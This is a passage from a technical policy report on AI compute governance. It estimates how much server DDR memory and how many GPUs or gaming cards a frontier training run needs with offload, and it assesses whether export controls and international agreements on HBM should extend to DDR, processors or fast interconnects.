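| Sunway SW26010-Pro | about 100 MB | DDR4 | 307 GB/s | 55 TFLOPS | 180 |
| SambaNova SN10 | 320 MB | DRAM | 100 GB/s | 325 TFLOPS | 3,250 |
| Four Graphcore GC200s | 3.6 GB | DDR4 | 20 GB/s | 1,000 TFLOPS | 50,000 |
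| Cerebras CS-2 | 40 GB | DRAM and flash | 150 GB/s | 7,500 TFLOPS | 50,000 |

The Sunway chip and the H200 need about the same number of operations per byte. The Sunway chip can use DDR4 because its arithmetic is eighteen times slower than the H200's. A country without HBM could build similar processors with an older manufacturing process, such as the Sunway chip's 14 nm, but it would need tens of thousands of them to match a few thousand H200s, along with the buildings, power and network to run them.

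The alternative is a fast chip with much more SRAM. By the same bound, a chip with peak speed $P$ and outside bandwidth $W$ needs at least $8(P/W)^2$ bytes of SRAM. For 1 PFLOPS and 500 GB/s, this is 32 MB. If software reached only a quarter of the ideal intensity, the chip would need sixteen times as much, or 512 MB. The GC200 has 1.1 MB of SRAM per square millimetre, counting the space for its cores, so 512 MB would take up about 470 mm², over half the area of the largest chip that standard equipment can print in one piece.

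Using SRAM to replace HBM's capacity as well would be far more expensive. The WSE-3 takes up nearly a whole wafer but has less than a third of the H200's 141 GB of memory. Groq's inference chips each have 230 MB of SRAM and no HBM, and serving a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 576 of them, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. Training the same model at 16 bytes per parameter would take almost 4,900 chips just to hold the model states. Any practical design would therefore still need a large amount of DDR.

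SRAM is part of the processor, so a country needs advanced logic manufacturing to make these chips. TSMC made both the GC200 and the WSE-2 on a 7 nm process. Very large chips are more likely to contain defects, and a wafer-sized chip always has some, so the design needs spare cores. However, these chips don't need the advanced packaging that HBM does.

A standard wafer has room for about sixty chips the size of the GC200, so 100,000 of them would take around 1,700 wafers, before allowing for defects. A country with even a modest 7 nm production line could probably make that many. An HBM control therefore constrains such a country less than one that must also import its processors. An agreement would have to cover logic chips too to stop a country that can make its own.

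A country that began designing these chips and their software only after an HBM control took effect would probably need several years before it could train large models with them. Graphcore's first processor became available in 2018, about two years after the company was founded, and SambaNova's compiler still gave unstable results in tests that Peng and colleagues published in 2023.

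## A frontier training run calculated on server DRAM

Nobody appears to have trained a frontier model with its states in server memory, so the amount of DDR required has to be calculated. The calculation covers how many devices it takes to hold the model and how many it takes to finish the computation in a reasonable time. Offload can reduce only the number needed to hold the model.

### Assumptions

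The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Newer models have probably used more, because frontier training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, a frontier run at the end of 2026 would take more than ten times as much compute as Grok 4.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations | Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 |
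| Parameters | 1 trillion, all used for every token | round number |
| Training text | 83 trillion tokens | six operations per parameter per token |
| Shape of the model | 128 layers, each 25,600 wide | the trillion-parameter example in *ZeRO-Infinity* |
| Model states | 16 bytes per parameter | usual mixed-precision layout |
| Batch | 16 million tokens | between a low and a high estimate, explained below |
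| Duration | nine months | Epoch AI's limit for a worthwhile run |
| Speed of a data-centre GPU | 250 TFLOPS | roughly what offload systems reached on one GH200 |
| Speed of a gaming card | 30 TFLOPS | RTX 3090 with MegaTrain |
| DDR per server | 2 TB | lower end of the usual 2–4 TB maximum |

The limit on duration comes from Epoch AI's work on the longest sensible training run. If a run would take more than about nine months, the developer does better to start later, with better chips and algorithms.

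### Memory

At 16 bytes each, a trillion parameters take up 16 TB, which fills eight servers with 2 TB of DDR each. In practice, the developer would want nine or ten servers, because the operating system and buffers need memory too. Without offload, holding the same data in HBM would take 114 H200s.

Activations need more room than the model states. By the formula in *ZeRO-Infinity*, one checkpoint per layer takes

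$$2 \times 25{,}600 \times 128 \approx 6.6 \text{ MB}$$

per token, or 105 TB for a batch of 16 million tokens. A cluster that works through the batch in several parts needs less at any one time. Each GPU also needs working space. For a model of this shape, Rajbhandari and colleagues calculate about 10 GB for the largest weight matrix and its gradients, and nearly 4 GB to recompute one layer's activations for 4,096 tokens.

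A large cluster can easily hold all of this in HBM. Split evenly between 10,000 accelerators, the model states take 1.6 GB per accelerator and the checkpoints take 10.5 GB. With the working space, the total is about 26 GB per accelerator, less than a fifth of an H200's HBM. A developer with 10,000 H200s has almost no reason to use DDR for capacity.

### Computation

Ten thousand accelerators aren't enough to train the model, though. At 250 TFLOPS per device, the run takes

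$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{250 \times 10^{12}} = 2 \times 10^{12} \text{ seconds} \approx 63{,}000 \text{ device-years}$$

so 10,000 devices would need over six years. Finishing in nine months takes about 84,500. If the GPU is an RTX 3090 at 30 TFLOPS, the run takes about 530,000 device-years, and the nine-month cluster has 704,000 cards.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, or 28,000 device-years. Together with the estimate of $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, this implies that each H100 averaged about 565 TFLOPS, over half its 16-bit peak. That is high for such a large run, and Epoch AI warns that both figures rest largely on vague public statements by xAI. If that average is right, 250 TFLOPS is too low by a factor of about two for a cluster that doesn't need offload.

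With offload, eight H200s, one in each of the eight servers, could hold the trillion-parameter model, but they would take about 7,900 years to train it. The 114 H200s needed to hold it without offload would take about 560 years. Offload reduces the minimum number of GPUs by a factor of fourteen, but finishing the run in nine months would need about 740 times as many GPUs as even the larger group of 114.

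A single data centre could supply the 84,500 GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, which could finish the run in about a month. Epoch AI now lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre.

The gaming cards would be much harder to house and hide. An RTX 3090 is rated at 350 watts. With the allowances for other hardware and cooling that Epoch AI uses for Grok 4, the run would consume about 3,000 GWh, nearly ten times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. It would draw an average of 450 MW over nine months.

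### When offload reduces the number of GPUs

The trillion-parameter run is an example of a more general rule. Let $N$ be the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, $m$ the memory of one device, $F$ its speed and $t$ the time available. The developer needs $16N/m$ devices to hold the model states and $6ND/(Ft)$ to do the computation. The second number is larger if

$$D > \frac{8Ft}{3m}$$

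The number of parameters cancels out, leaving a threshold in training tokens above which the GPUs needed to finish on time also have enough memory for the model states. For H200s at 250 TFLOPS and a nine-month run, the threshold is about 110 billion tokens. Pre-training uses trillions, so a developer with enough H200s to finish in nine months already has enough HBM, whatever the model's size. For RTX 3090s, with 24 GB each, the threshold is about 80 billion tokens.

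For a mixture-of-experts model that, like DeepSeek-V3, stores eighteen parameters for each one it uses, the H200 threshold rises to about 2 trillion tokens, still well below the 83 trillion assumed here.

Fine-tuning usually falls on the other side of the threshold, where memory rather than computation determines how many GPUs are needed. Suppose a developer wants to fine-tune the trillion-parameter model on 100 million tokens within a week. The computation takes only four H200s, but holding the model states takes 114. With offload, eight H200s in eight servers are enough. An HBM control would therefore lose most of its effect on capacity for developers adapting existing large models.

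### How large a batch is useful

A large cluster has a further limit, which also affects how useful DDR is. All the devices share one batch, so each gets fewer tokens per step as devices are added, and the developer can't simply enlarge the batch to compensate.

Each step follows the average gradient over the batch. A bigger batch gives a more accurate average, but beyond a certain point, called the critical batch size, the extra accuracy does little to speed up learning. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, use a formula from earlier work for the progress made by one step:

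$$\Delta L = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + b_{\text{crit}}/b}$$

Here $b$ is the batch size, $b_{\text{crit}}$ the critical batch size and $\Delta L_{\max}$ the progress a step would make with an infinitely large batch. At the critical size, a step makes half the maximum progress. Doubling the batch from there raises that share to two thirds, so twice as many GPUs make training only a third faster.

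Estimates of the critical size for a frontier run vary widely. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph usually assume a batch of 4 million tokens. *Power Lines* (2025) quotes a fit from experiments with a 302-million-parameter model:

$$b_{\text{crit}} = 22.91 \times D^{0.47} \text{ tokens}$$

For 83 trillion tokens, this gives 80 million, but that extrapolates far beyond a model of that size. The 16 million tokens assumed here fall near the middle on a logarithmic scale.

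Studies agree more on what the critical batch size depends on. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that it grows with the number of training tokens and hardly changes with the number of parameters. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports that it rises during training, and that earlier studies found it grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. Making a model larger therefore doesn't by itself let more devices train it efficiently.

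### From the memory link to the network

With 84,500 GPUs, a batch of 16 million tokens gives each GPU about 190 tokens per step, far too few to stream weights over PCIe efficiently. At 250 TFLOPS and 64 GB/s, a GPU that fetches all the weights itself needs about 3,900 tokens for computation to take as long as the transfer. With 190, it would compute for about 5% of the time. If the eight GPUs in a server each fetched an eighth of the weights and exchanged them over fast links, each would compute for about 40% of the time.

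Keeping the model states in HBM and splitting them evenly across the cluster, as ZeRO-3 does, doesn't solve this. In each step, every GPU would still have to receive all the weights three times and pass on the gradients once, about 8 TB in total. The batch size and length of the run allow only 4.5 seconds per step. At 50 GB/s per GPU, the transfer would take 160 seconds, or 20 if the GPUs in each server shared the work.

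Large clusters therefore leave the weights where they are and send activations from one GPU to the next. For example, the eight GPUs in a server could split each layer between them, and sixteen servers could each take eight of the model's 128 layers. One copy of the model then occupies 128 GPUs, and the cluster trains 660 copies in parallel, each on its own share of the batch. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give formulas for the traffic this creates:

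| Data each GPU receives per step | Amount | Link | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients and weights exchanged between copies | 31 GB | network, 50 GB/s | 0.6 s |
| Activations exchanged within a layer | 35 GB | links inside the server, 450 GB/s | 0.1 s |
| Activations passed between servers | 0.3 GB | network, 50 GB/s | under 0.01 s |

This fits easily into 4.5 seconds. It takes more HBM than an even split, because every copy keeps its own weights and gradients, which come to 31 GB per GPU. The optimizer states add only 0.14 GB, because the 660 copies can divide them among themselves. Moving those states to DDR would free almost no HBM.

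Adding GPUs to this cluster increases the load on the network, because each GPU still exchanges 31 GB per step but the steps get shorter. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model, which assumes data-centre networks, moving data starts to seriously lower GPU utilisation in three-month runs of more than about $10^{28}$ operations, twenty times the size of this run.

The 704,000 gaming cards would put more strain on their network because each card does less computation per step. With the same layout, an eight-card server would need about 440 Gbps of bandwidth, more than a typical data-centre adapter provides. Giving each of the 128 layers its own server reduces this to 55 Gbps. But to keep all 128 servers busy, each copy must divide its 23,000 tokens into at least 255 pieces of about 90 tokens. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, an RTX 3090 can work efficiently on pieces that small if it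 reads the weights from its own GDDR. If it had to fetch the weights from DDR over PCIe for each piece, it would be idle most of the time.

The weights would fit in GDDR. Each card would hold about a billion parameters, or 2 GB of 16-bit weights. The cards would have 17 PB of GDDR in total, about a thousand times the size of the model states. So even a frontier run without any HBM could use GDDR instead and would barely need to offload to DDR, because a cluster with enough computing power would also have plenty of fast memory.

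### A run of $10^{24}$ operations

The conclusion is different for smaller runs. A run of $10^{24}$ operations is about three times as large as the one that trained GPT-3. When Epoch AI surveyed large-scale models some years ago, most models with downloadable weights had used between $10^{23}$ and $10^{24}$ operations.

At 30 TFLOPS, the run takes about 1,060 GPU-years, so 1,400 RTX 3090s could finish it in nine months. Newer cards do much better. The RTX 4090 in the LLMQ tests processed 1,300 tokens per second with 16-bit numbers while training a 14-billion-parameter model, or about 115 TFLOPS. At that speed, 370 cards are enough:

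| Computation | Data-centre GPUs (250 TFLOPS) | RTX 4090s (115 TFLOPS) | RTX 3090s (30 TFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ | 170 | 370 | 1,400 |
| $10^{25}$ | 1,700 | 3,700 | 14,000 |
| $5 \times 10^{26}$ | 84,500 | 184,000 | 704,000 |
| $5 \times 10^{27}$ | 845,000 | 1.8 million | 7.0 million |

These are the numbers needed for a nine-month run with perfect scaling, so real clusters would have to be larger.

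Under the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, $10^{24}$ operations are enough to train a 91-billion-parameter model on 1.8 trillion tokens. The model states take up 1.5 TB. They would also fit in the 370 RTX 4090s, which together have 8.9 TB of GDDR, but the cards would then have to exchange weights over slow links.

Here DDR offers a practical alternative. Each server can keep its own copy of the weights and gradients in DDR and stream the weights to its cards, as RoundPipe does. With a batch of 4 million tokens, each card gets about 10,900 tokens per step. It needs only about 4,800 for computation to take as long as the transfers over PCIe 4.0, even if it fetches all the weights itself. The servers exchange gradients and updated weights once per step. A step lasts 52 seconds, so the exchange requires about 56 Gbps per server, which an ordinary 100 Gbps network card can handle.

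Each of the 46 servers would need about 390 GB of DDR, including its share of the optimizer states. That comes to 18 TB for the cluster. Renting all 46 for nine months would cost about $700,000 at the $2.32 an hour that Luo and colleagues give for an eight-card server. Nobody has demonstrated such a run, but the hardware is within reach of a medium-sized company, and an HBM control wouldn't affect it.

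In this run, DDR mainly makes up for slow links between the cards. At the frontier, each device gets too few tokens for DDR to do this. At the same rental price, the frontier run would cost about $350 million on RTX 4090s, less than the $490 million that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. The developer's difficulty would be finding 184,000 cards and making them work as one machine, not paying the hourly price.

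### World DRAM output

The world will produce an estimated 40 exabytes (40 million TB) of DRAM in 2026, according to a Commercial Times report cited in TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025). At that rate, memory makers produce the 16 TB needed for the trillion-parameter model every 13 seconds.

Servers take 38% of all DRAM output measured in bits, or about 15 EB, according to Pant (2026) in *Forecast*, a market study by the research firm Gartner. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* projects roughly 70% for data centres. The two figures probably measure different things, perhaps bits in the first and production capacity or spending in the second. The table uses the lower figure, which makes the run's share look larger, and a price of $15 per GB.

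| Purchase | DRAM | Share of server DRAM output in 2026 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states | 16 TB | 0.0001% | $240,000 |
| Model states and all activation checkpoints | 121 TB | 0.0008% | $1.8 million |
| 2 TB for each server in the cluster of 84,500 GPUs | 21 PB | 0.14% | $320 million |
| 2 TB for each server in the cluster of 704,000 gaming cards | 176 PB | 1.2% | $2.6 billion |

The last two rows are for servers filled with far more memory than the run needs. Even so, the cluster of data-centre GPUs would use about half a day of the world's server DRAM output.

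Individual buyers already contract for far more DRAM than this. CSIS reports that OpenAI secured agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, about 40% of world output. If each wafer yielded the world average number of bytes, they would supply 16 EB a year, a million times the size of the run's model states.

A general cut in DDR production would therefore have to be extreme to prevent the run. If output fell by 99.9%, the remaining 40 PB a year could still hold 2,500 copies of the model states.

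HBM supplies are smaller, but still large compared with one run. The Commercial Times report puts cloud companies' consumption of high-speed memory, mainly HBM and GDDR7, at about 3 EB in 2026. The 84,500 H200s contain 12 PB of HBM, or 0.4% of that. A gigabyte of HBM uses three times as much production capacity as a gigabyte of standard DRAM according to a Micron executive, and four times as much according to the Commercial Times report. Memory makers could therefore have used the capacity for those 12 PB to produce 36 to 48 PB of standard DRAM.

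Even China's limited HBM production might be enough for a frontier run. Freed and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies could make enough HBM in 2026 for about 600,000 chips comparable to the H100, seven times as many as the run needs, though they call their figures highly uncertain. An HBM limit would have to be very tight, or restrict who may buy the chips, to stop a single run of this size. It could still greatly reduce how many runs like this can happen at once worldwide, because each needs tens of thousands of fast accelerators.

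### What the memory costs in a shortage

The price of $15 per GB is close to the average for all DRAM sold in 2026. TrendForce (2026) forecasts revenue of $618.7 billion for the year, or about $15.50 per GB if the industry ships 40 EB. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) reports that Samsung had second-quarter revenue of $61 billion and a market share of 39.4%, which implies $155 billion for the whole industry. If a quarter of the year's 40 EB shipped in those three months, the average is again about $15.50 per GB.

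Both averages include HBM, which sells for more than most DRAM, so they only roughly indicate the price of DDR. They match the February contract price of $13 to $15 for server modules, but prices have risen a lot since then. Industry revenue grew another 24.5% in the third quarter, which would mean about $19 per GB if shipments stayed level. TrendForce forecasts revenue of $903 billion for 2027, which would mean about $20 per GB if output grows by 10% to 15%, the range in the Commercial Times report.

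At $20, DDR for the model states would cost $320,000. At the highest spot price quoted in February, $39, it would cost $624,000, or 0.13% of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole Grok 4 run. Adding DDR for every activation checkpoint at that price would bring the total to $4.7 million, or about 1% of the estimate.

The shortage matters more if a developer fills every server to 2 TB. This costs billions of dollars for the gaming-card cluster, but a well-planned frontier run doesn't need that much memory. For the $10^{24}$ run, 18 TB costs $270,000 at $15 per GB, compared with $700,000 to rent the servers. Rent normally includes memory, so the developer would pay for it separately only when buying the hardware. High memory prices could therefore be a nuisance for small developers while barely affecting frontier ones.

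### Changing the assumptions

Most of the assumptions about memory could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the result:

| Change | Model states | GPUs for nine months | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 TB | 84,500 | – |
| 12 or 20 bytes per parameter | 12 or 20 TB | 84,500 | none |
| 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens | 33 TB | 84,500 | none |
| 10 trillion parameters, with 1 trillion used per token | 160 TB | 84,500 | none |
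| Two years instead of nine months | 16 TB | 32,000 | smaller cluster, more tokens per GPU |
| 1,233 TFLOPS per GPU | 16 TB | 17,000 | much smaller cluster |
| $5 \times 10^{27}$ operations | 16 TB | 845,000 | offload helps even less |
| $10^{24}$ operations, 91 billion parameters | 1.5 TB | 170 | gaming cards with DDR become practical |

NVIDIA measured 1,233 TFLOPS on its GB300 while training DeepSeek-V3. At that speed, the cluster shrinks from 84,500 GPUs to 17,000, a bigger change than any plausible amount of DDR could make. Controlling the best accelerators therefore matters more for a frontier run than controlling the memory in their servers.

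The size of the run matters even more. Under the 20-tokens rule, memory grows in proportion to the number of parameters, but computation grows with the square of that number. A model with ten times as many parameters needs ten times the memory and a hundred times the computation. DDR therefore accounts for less of a developer's shortfall as runs get larger.

Increasing the batch from 4 million to 80 million tokens affects DDR's usefulness more than it affects the number of GPUs, raising the tokens per GPU from about 47 to 950. Streaming weights from DDR requires about 490 tokens per GPU when eight GPUs share the loading, so it could work with the larger batch if each server could hold all the weights and read them quickly enough. The extra memory would cost little, since activation checkpoints for the whole batch would take 524 TB.

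The calculation also assumes that developers have GDDR or HBM. Without either, each processor's speed depends on how fast it can compute using DDR. China's Sunway processors averaged about 10 TFLOPS each in BaGuaLu. At that speed, the frontier run would need 2.1 million of them for nine months, more than twenty times as many as BaGuaLu used.

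## Where memory rules stop, and the arguments for extending them to DDR

US export rules restrict HBM but not DDR modules. They distinguish the two by bandwidth, so a buyer can fill any number of servers with DDR without triggering the restriction. Whether this gap is serious depends on how large a training run an agreement needs to prevent, and on what else the agreement controls.

### The US control on HBM

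The US began restricting HBM exports in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. Exporters need a licence to send HBM to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau's policy is to refuse licences for companies headquartered in those countries and to approve them for foreign companies that operate there.

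The rule covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 GB/s per square millimetre, which an exporter calculates as

$$\text{bandwidth density} = \frac{\text{bandwidth of the package or stack}}{\text{area of the package or stack}}$$

The bureau chose to limit density because a limit on bandwidth alone would let chip designers use more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. The density limit applies whether or not the memory meets the HBM standards of JEDEC, the industry's standards body. All HBM in production in 2024 exceeded this limit.

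The next table applies the measure to three kinds of memory, using approximate package sizes.

| Memory | Bandwidth | Area | Bandwidth density |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E stack | about 1,000 GB/s | 120 mm² | 8 GB/s per mm² |
| GDDR7 chip in an RTX 5090 | 112 GB/s | 170 mm² | 0.7 GB/s per mm² |
| DDR5-5600 chip with eight data lines | 5.6 GB/s | 100 mm² | 0.06 GB/s per mm² |

DDR5 would have to be about 36 times as fast in the same space to reach the limit, and GDDR7 is also below it, by a factor of three. For frontier training, leaving GDDR out of the controls matters more than leaving out DDR, because a cluster of gaming cards large enough for such a run would barely need DDR.

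This limit also excludes HBM already in the same package as a processor. Separate rules cover finished AI chips, mostly based on their processing performance.

Companies from the US and allied countries can send some HBM to packaging plants in restricted countries without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* allows this only for HBM with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per mm². The exporter must check that the HBM comes back inside finished chips. If the count is off by more than 1%, the exporter must resolve the discrepancy or report it within 60 days. A temporary general licence also permits some supply-chain work in China, but it expires on 31 December 2026, according to *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*.

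### DRAM factories and later rules

The December 2024 rule affects DDR in one indirect way, through limits on equipment for Chinese factories that make advanced DRAM. DRAM used to count as advanced if it was made with a process of 18 nm or below. It now counts if each memory cell takes up less than 0.0019 square micrometres, or if the memory holds more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The density test is mainly meant to cover stacked memory such as HBM, but the cell-size test applies to any DRAM, including chips for ordinary modules. The US therefore restricts China's ability to make the newest DDR, but the HBM rule doesn't stop Chinese companies from buying it.

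CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is turning to custom 3D DRAM because US rules block its access to HBM tools, according to *China's CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026). If such memory were fast enough, it would count as HBM under the US definition, whatever CXMT called it. But limits on HBM exports don't affect memory that a Chinese company makes for Chinese customers. The US can affect that production only through controls on equipment, and the 2024 rule already covers some deposition tools for 3D DRAM.

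A US bill, the MATCH Act, would apply the same equipment limits to allied countries such as South Korea and Japan. It could slow Chinese memory makers' expansion but would also burden Samsung's and SK hynix's factories in China, according to *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* (고, 2026).

Some US lawmakers want to restrict ordinary DRAM directly. Shilov (2026), in *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China*, reports that they asked the Commerce Department to ban imports of Chinese memory and to urge allies to do the same, citing national, economic and supply-chain security. An import ban wouldn't limit how much memory Chinese AI developers can get, and might leave more for them.

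Two rules from 2026 concern finished chips. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Eligible chips must have a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s and a total processing performance below 21,000. Total processing performance is roughly peak TFLOPS multiplied by the bit length of the operation, or about 15,800 for the H200. Applicants must also report the amount of DRAM in the chip's package and the speed of its links to other chips, but the rule limits neither.

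In November, the US began requiring licences for advanced chips that go into data centres serving Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s. The requirement specifically excludes separate HBM stacks. It is meant to stop companies from avoiding chip controls by using data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

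### Gaps in the HBM control itself

*The Critical Gaps in US Export Controls* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) compares an AI chip to a factory in which HBM is both the stockroom and the conveyor belt. It says every major AI chip maker now uses HBM. The RAND primer by Freed and colleagues makes the slightly weaker claim that HBM is part of most leading AI chips.

Grunewald and Akula describe several ways around the US control:

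- Chinese companies bought about 7 million HBM stacks from Samsung in the month before the rule took effect, on top of 6 million that Huawei and Baidu had already stockpiled.
- Some Taiwanese companies reportedly attached HBM loosely to very simple processors, so that buyers in China could remove it. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes this has stopped.
- Japanese and Dutch companies can still sell China some of the equipment that it needs to make HBM.
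- The US hasn't put CXMT on its main trade blacklist, the Entity List.

The 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. That is about nineteen times as many accelerators as a training run the size of Grok 4's would need if it lasted nine months and each chip ran at 250 TFLOPS. For a frontier run in China, these stockpiles are probably a bigger problem for memory controls than offload to DDR is.

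The estimate that Chinese companies could make enough HBM for 600,000 AI chips in 2026 also comes from Grunewald and Akula, not RAND, and it now looks optimistic. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping HBM from a source it hadn't named. Meanwhile, China's production of ordinary memory was booming, so the equipment limits seem to have held back HBM much more than DDR.

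### How strict the training limit is

Export controls are meant to hold back particular countries, but an international agreement could limit training everywhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, published a draft of such an agreement in 2025. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), a study supervised by a MIRI researcher, cites this work and suggests that a main goal might be to confirm that nobody is training new large models.

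DDR becomes more important as the definition of "large" gets stricter. The next table assumes nine-month runs on RTX 4090s at 115 TFLOPS each, with 20 training tokens and 16 bytes of model states per parameter.

| Size of run (operations) | Cards needed | Parameters | Model states | GDDR on those cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ | 4 | 9 billion | 0.15 TB | 0.10 TB |
| $10^{23}$ | 37 | 29 billion | 0.46 TB | 0.9 TB |
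| $10^{24}$ | 370 | 91 billion | 1.5 TB | 8.9 TB |
| $10^{25}$ | 3,700 | 290 billion | 4.6 TB | 89 TB |

In training runs below about $3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, the cards can't hold the model states without DDR. In larger runs they can, and DDR mainly helps them avoid exchanging weights over slow links. An agreement meant only to prevent runs of $10^{26}$ operations or more could largely leave DDR out. One with a limit of $10^{24}$ would have to account for clusters of a few hundred gaming cards, where DDR helps in practice.

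### The case for controlling HBM alone

The bureau restricts HBM because fast processors can't reach their full speed without equally fast memory. Grunewald and Akula also focus on HBM. They propose tighter limits on the equipment and companies that make it, and better enforcement against smuggling. They don't discuss offload, but their factory comparison suggests that DDR can add memory capacity but can't replace HBM's speed.

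The calculations for a frontier run support this view, since a developer with enough H200s to finish on time already has enough HBM. Chinese companies' purchases also support it. They bought millions of HBM stacks, and some suppliers were apparently willing to disguise shipments, even though anyone could buy DDR legally. The companies would have had little reason to do this if DDR were a good substitute. This evidence is only moderately strong, because Huawei's chips also run finished models, a task in which bandwidth often matters even more than in training, and because a company that prefers HBM might still manage without it.

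Gaming cards can train models without HBM, which is a problem for this position. But that is a reason to control GDDR or the cards themselves rather than DDR, because a DDR limit wouldn't stop a frontier run on gaming cards.

Processors whose only off-chip memory is DDR, like those in China's Sunway supercomputer, are a more direct challenge to a control that covers only HBM. A defender of such a control could answer that a training run the size of Grok 4's would take 2.1 million Sunway processors, and that a country would need years to develop faster chips with more SRAM. That answer is good enough for an agreement meant to gain a few years, but weaker for one meant to last decades.

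An HBM control does not effectively restrict small runs on gaming cards or fine-tuning with offload. Its defenders would have to argue that these activities are acceptable or that another rule should deal with them.

### The case for covering DDR

Neither Grunewald and Akula nor Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose limits on DDR. The argument that follows is this report's own, based on the technical results.

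Suppose an agreement sets a strict limit because its members believe that even a $10^{24}$ FLOP run could produce a dangerous model. Better algorithms could make this more plausible, since the same amount of computation would produce a more capable model. The 370 gaming cards needed for such a run contain no HBM, and gamers buy far more than 370. But taking away the host DDR could slow the cards greatly.

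A similar argument applies to fine-tuning. Without offload, a developer needs 114 H200s to fine-tune a trillion-parameter model, and a regulator might notice that many. Offloading to enough DDR reduces the number to eight, which is much easier to miss. If the agreement has already banned new frontier models, further training of existing ones may be the main remaining way to make models more capable.

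A limit on DDR would also help against countries that design their own processors to avoid HBM and GDDR, because those processors would still need DDR.

The main weakness of all three arguments is that each project needs little DDR. The $10^{24}$ run uses 18 TB, or about 280 modules of 64 GB. Even the 2.1 million Sunway processors would need about 200 PB, slightly over 1% of the server DRAM that factories will make in 2026. A shortage severe enough to prevent these projects would affect almost every other server user first.

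A DDR limit could also push developers to flash, which is slower but cheap. At September 2026 retail prices, enough flash to hold the states of a trillion-parameter model costs about $4,500.

### The cost of regulating memory in every server

The HBM rule covers few companies and shipments. The bureau expected its exception for packaging plants to produce about ten reports a year. By contrast, all the server DRAM made in 2026 would fill around 230 million 64 GB modules.

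Tracking that is accurate enough for HBM would not be accurate enough for DDR. A regulator who lost track of 1% of this year's server DRAM would miss 150 PB, enough for over 8,000 runs of $10^{24}$ operations. Losing track of 1% of the roughly 3 EB of high-speed memory that cloud companies will use in 2026 would also be serious, because 30 PB could equip about 200,000 H200s. But a buyer of the missing HBM would still need processors and advanced packaging, while anyone with a compatible server could plug in a missing DDR module.

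Existing modules are an even larger problem. If server DRAM output has grown by 20% a year, factories have made about 65 EB of it in the past seven years, and much of it probably still works. A $10^{24}$ run needs less than a millionth of that. A limit on new production would not remove this stock, and developers can use CXL cards to put old modules in new servers.

The current shortage would make a DDR limit more costly for hospitals, banks and other users that have nothing to do with AI training, because the limit would raise prices further.

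A supporter of DDR controls might reply that regulators could limit how much memory a server with accelerators may contain, rather than track every module. For example, the $10^{24}$ run needs about 390 GB of DDR in each eight-card server, so a limit of 256 GB would disrupt it.

This is a better rule than a limit on production, but it also has problems. A technician can add or remove modules in minutes, so occasional inspections could miss violations. Developers could move some of the data to flash. The rule would also interfere with permitted uses, since servers that run AI models often keep KV caches in host memory.

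Most importantly, an inspector who can open a server to count its memory can also count its accelerators. For pre-training, the number of accelerators is a much better guide to how large a run the owner could complete. A memory limit would add more for fine-tuning, which may need only a few accelerators, but flash would weaken the limit there too.

### Controlling processors and fast links

Another option is to leave DDR uncontrolled and restrict processors and the fast links between them, which DDR can't replace. Training always needs processors, and large runs usually need fast links. US export rules already limit processors by their performance. A performance limit applies whether a chip uses HBM, GDDR or DDR, so offload doesn't get around it.

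Processor limits have gaps. Gaming cards have many ordinary buyers, although regulators could still look for groups of several hundred cards. A country with its own chip factories wouldn't depend on imports, so an agreement would have to cover those factories too. Both tasks are difficult, but they involve fewer products than a DDR limit would. Each additional processor a regulator finds also reduces how much training is possible, while finding another terabyte of DDR usually doesn't.

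Limits on fast links have more explicit support. Sarbakysh and Moskvin credit Kulp and colleagues with introducing the idea in 2024. Chips would come in small sets that their owners couldn't easily connect to other chips. The main attraction is that companies could keep using their accelerators to run finished models, because separate copies of a model don't have to communicate, as they do in training to exchange gradients.

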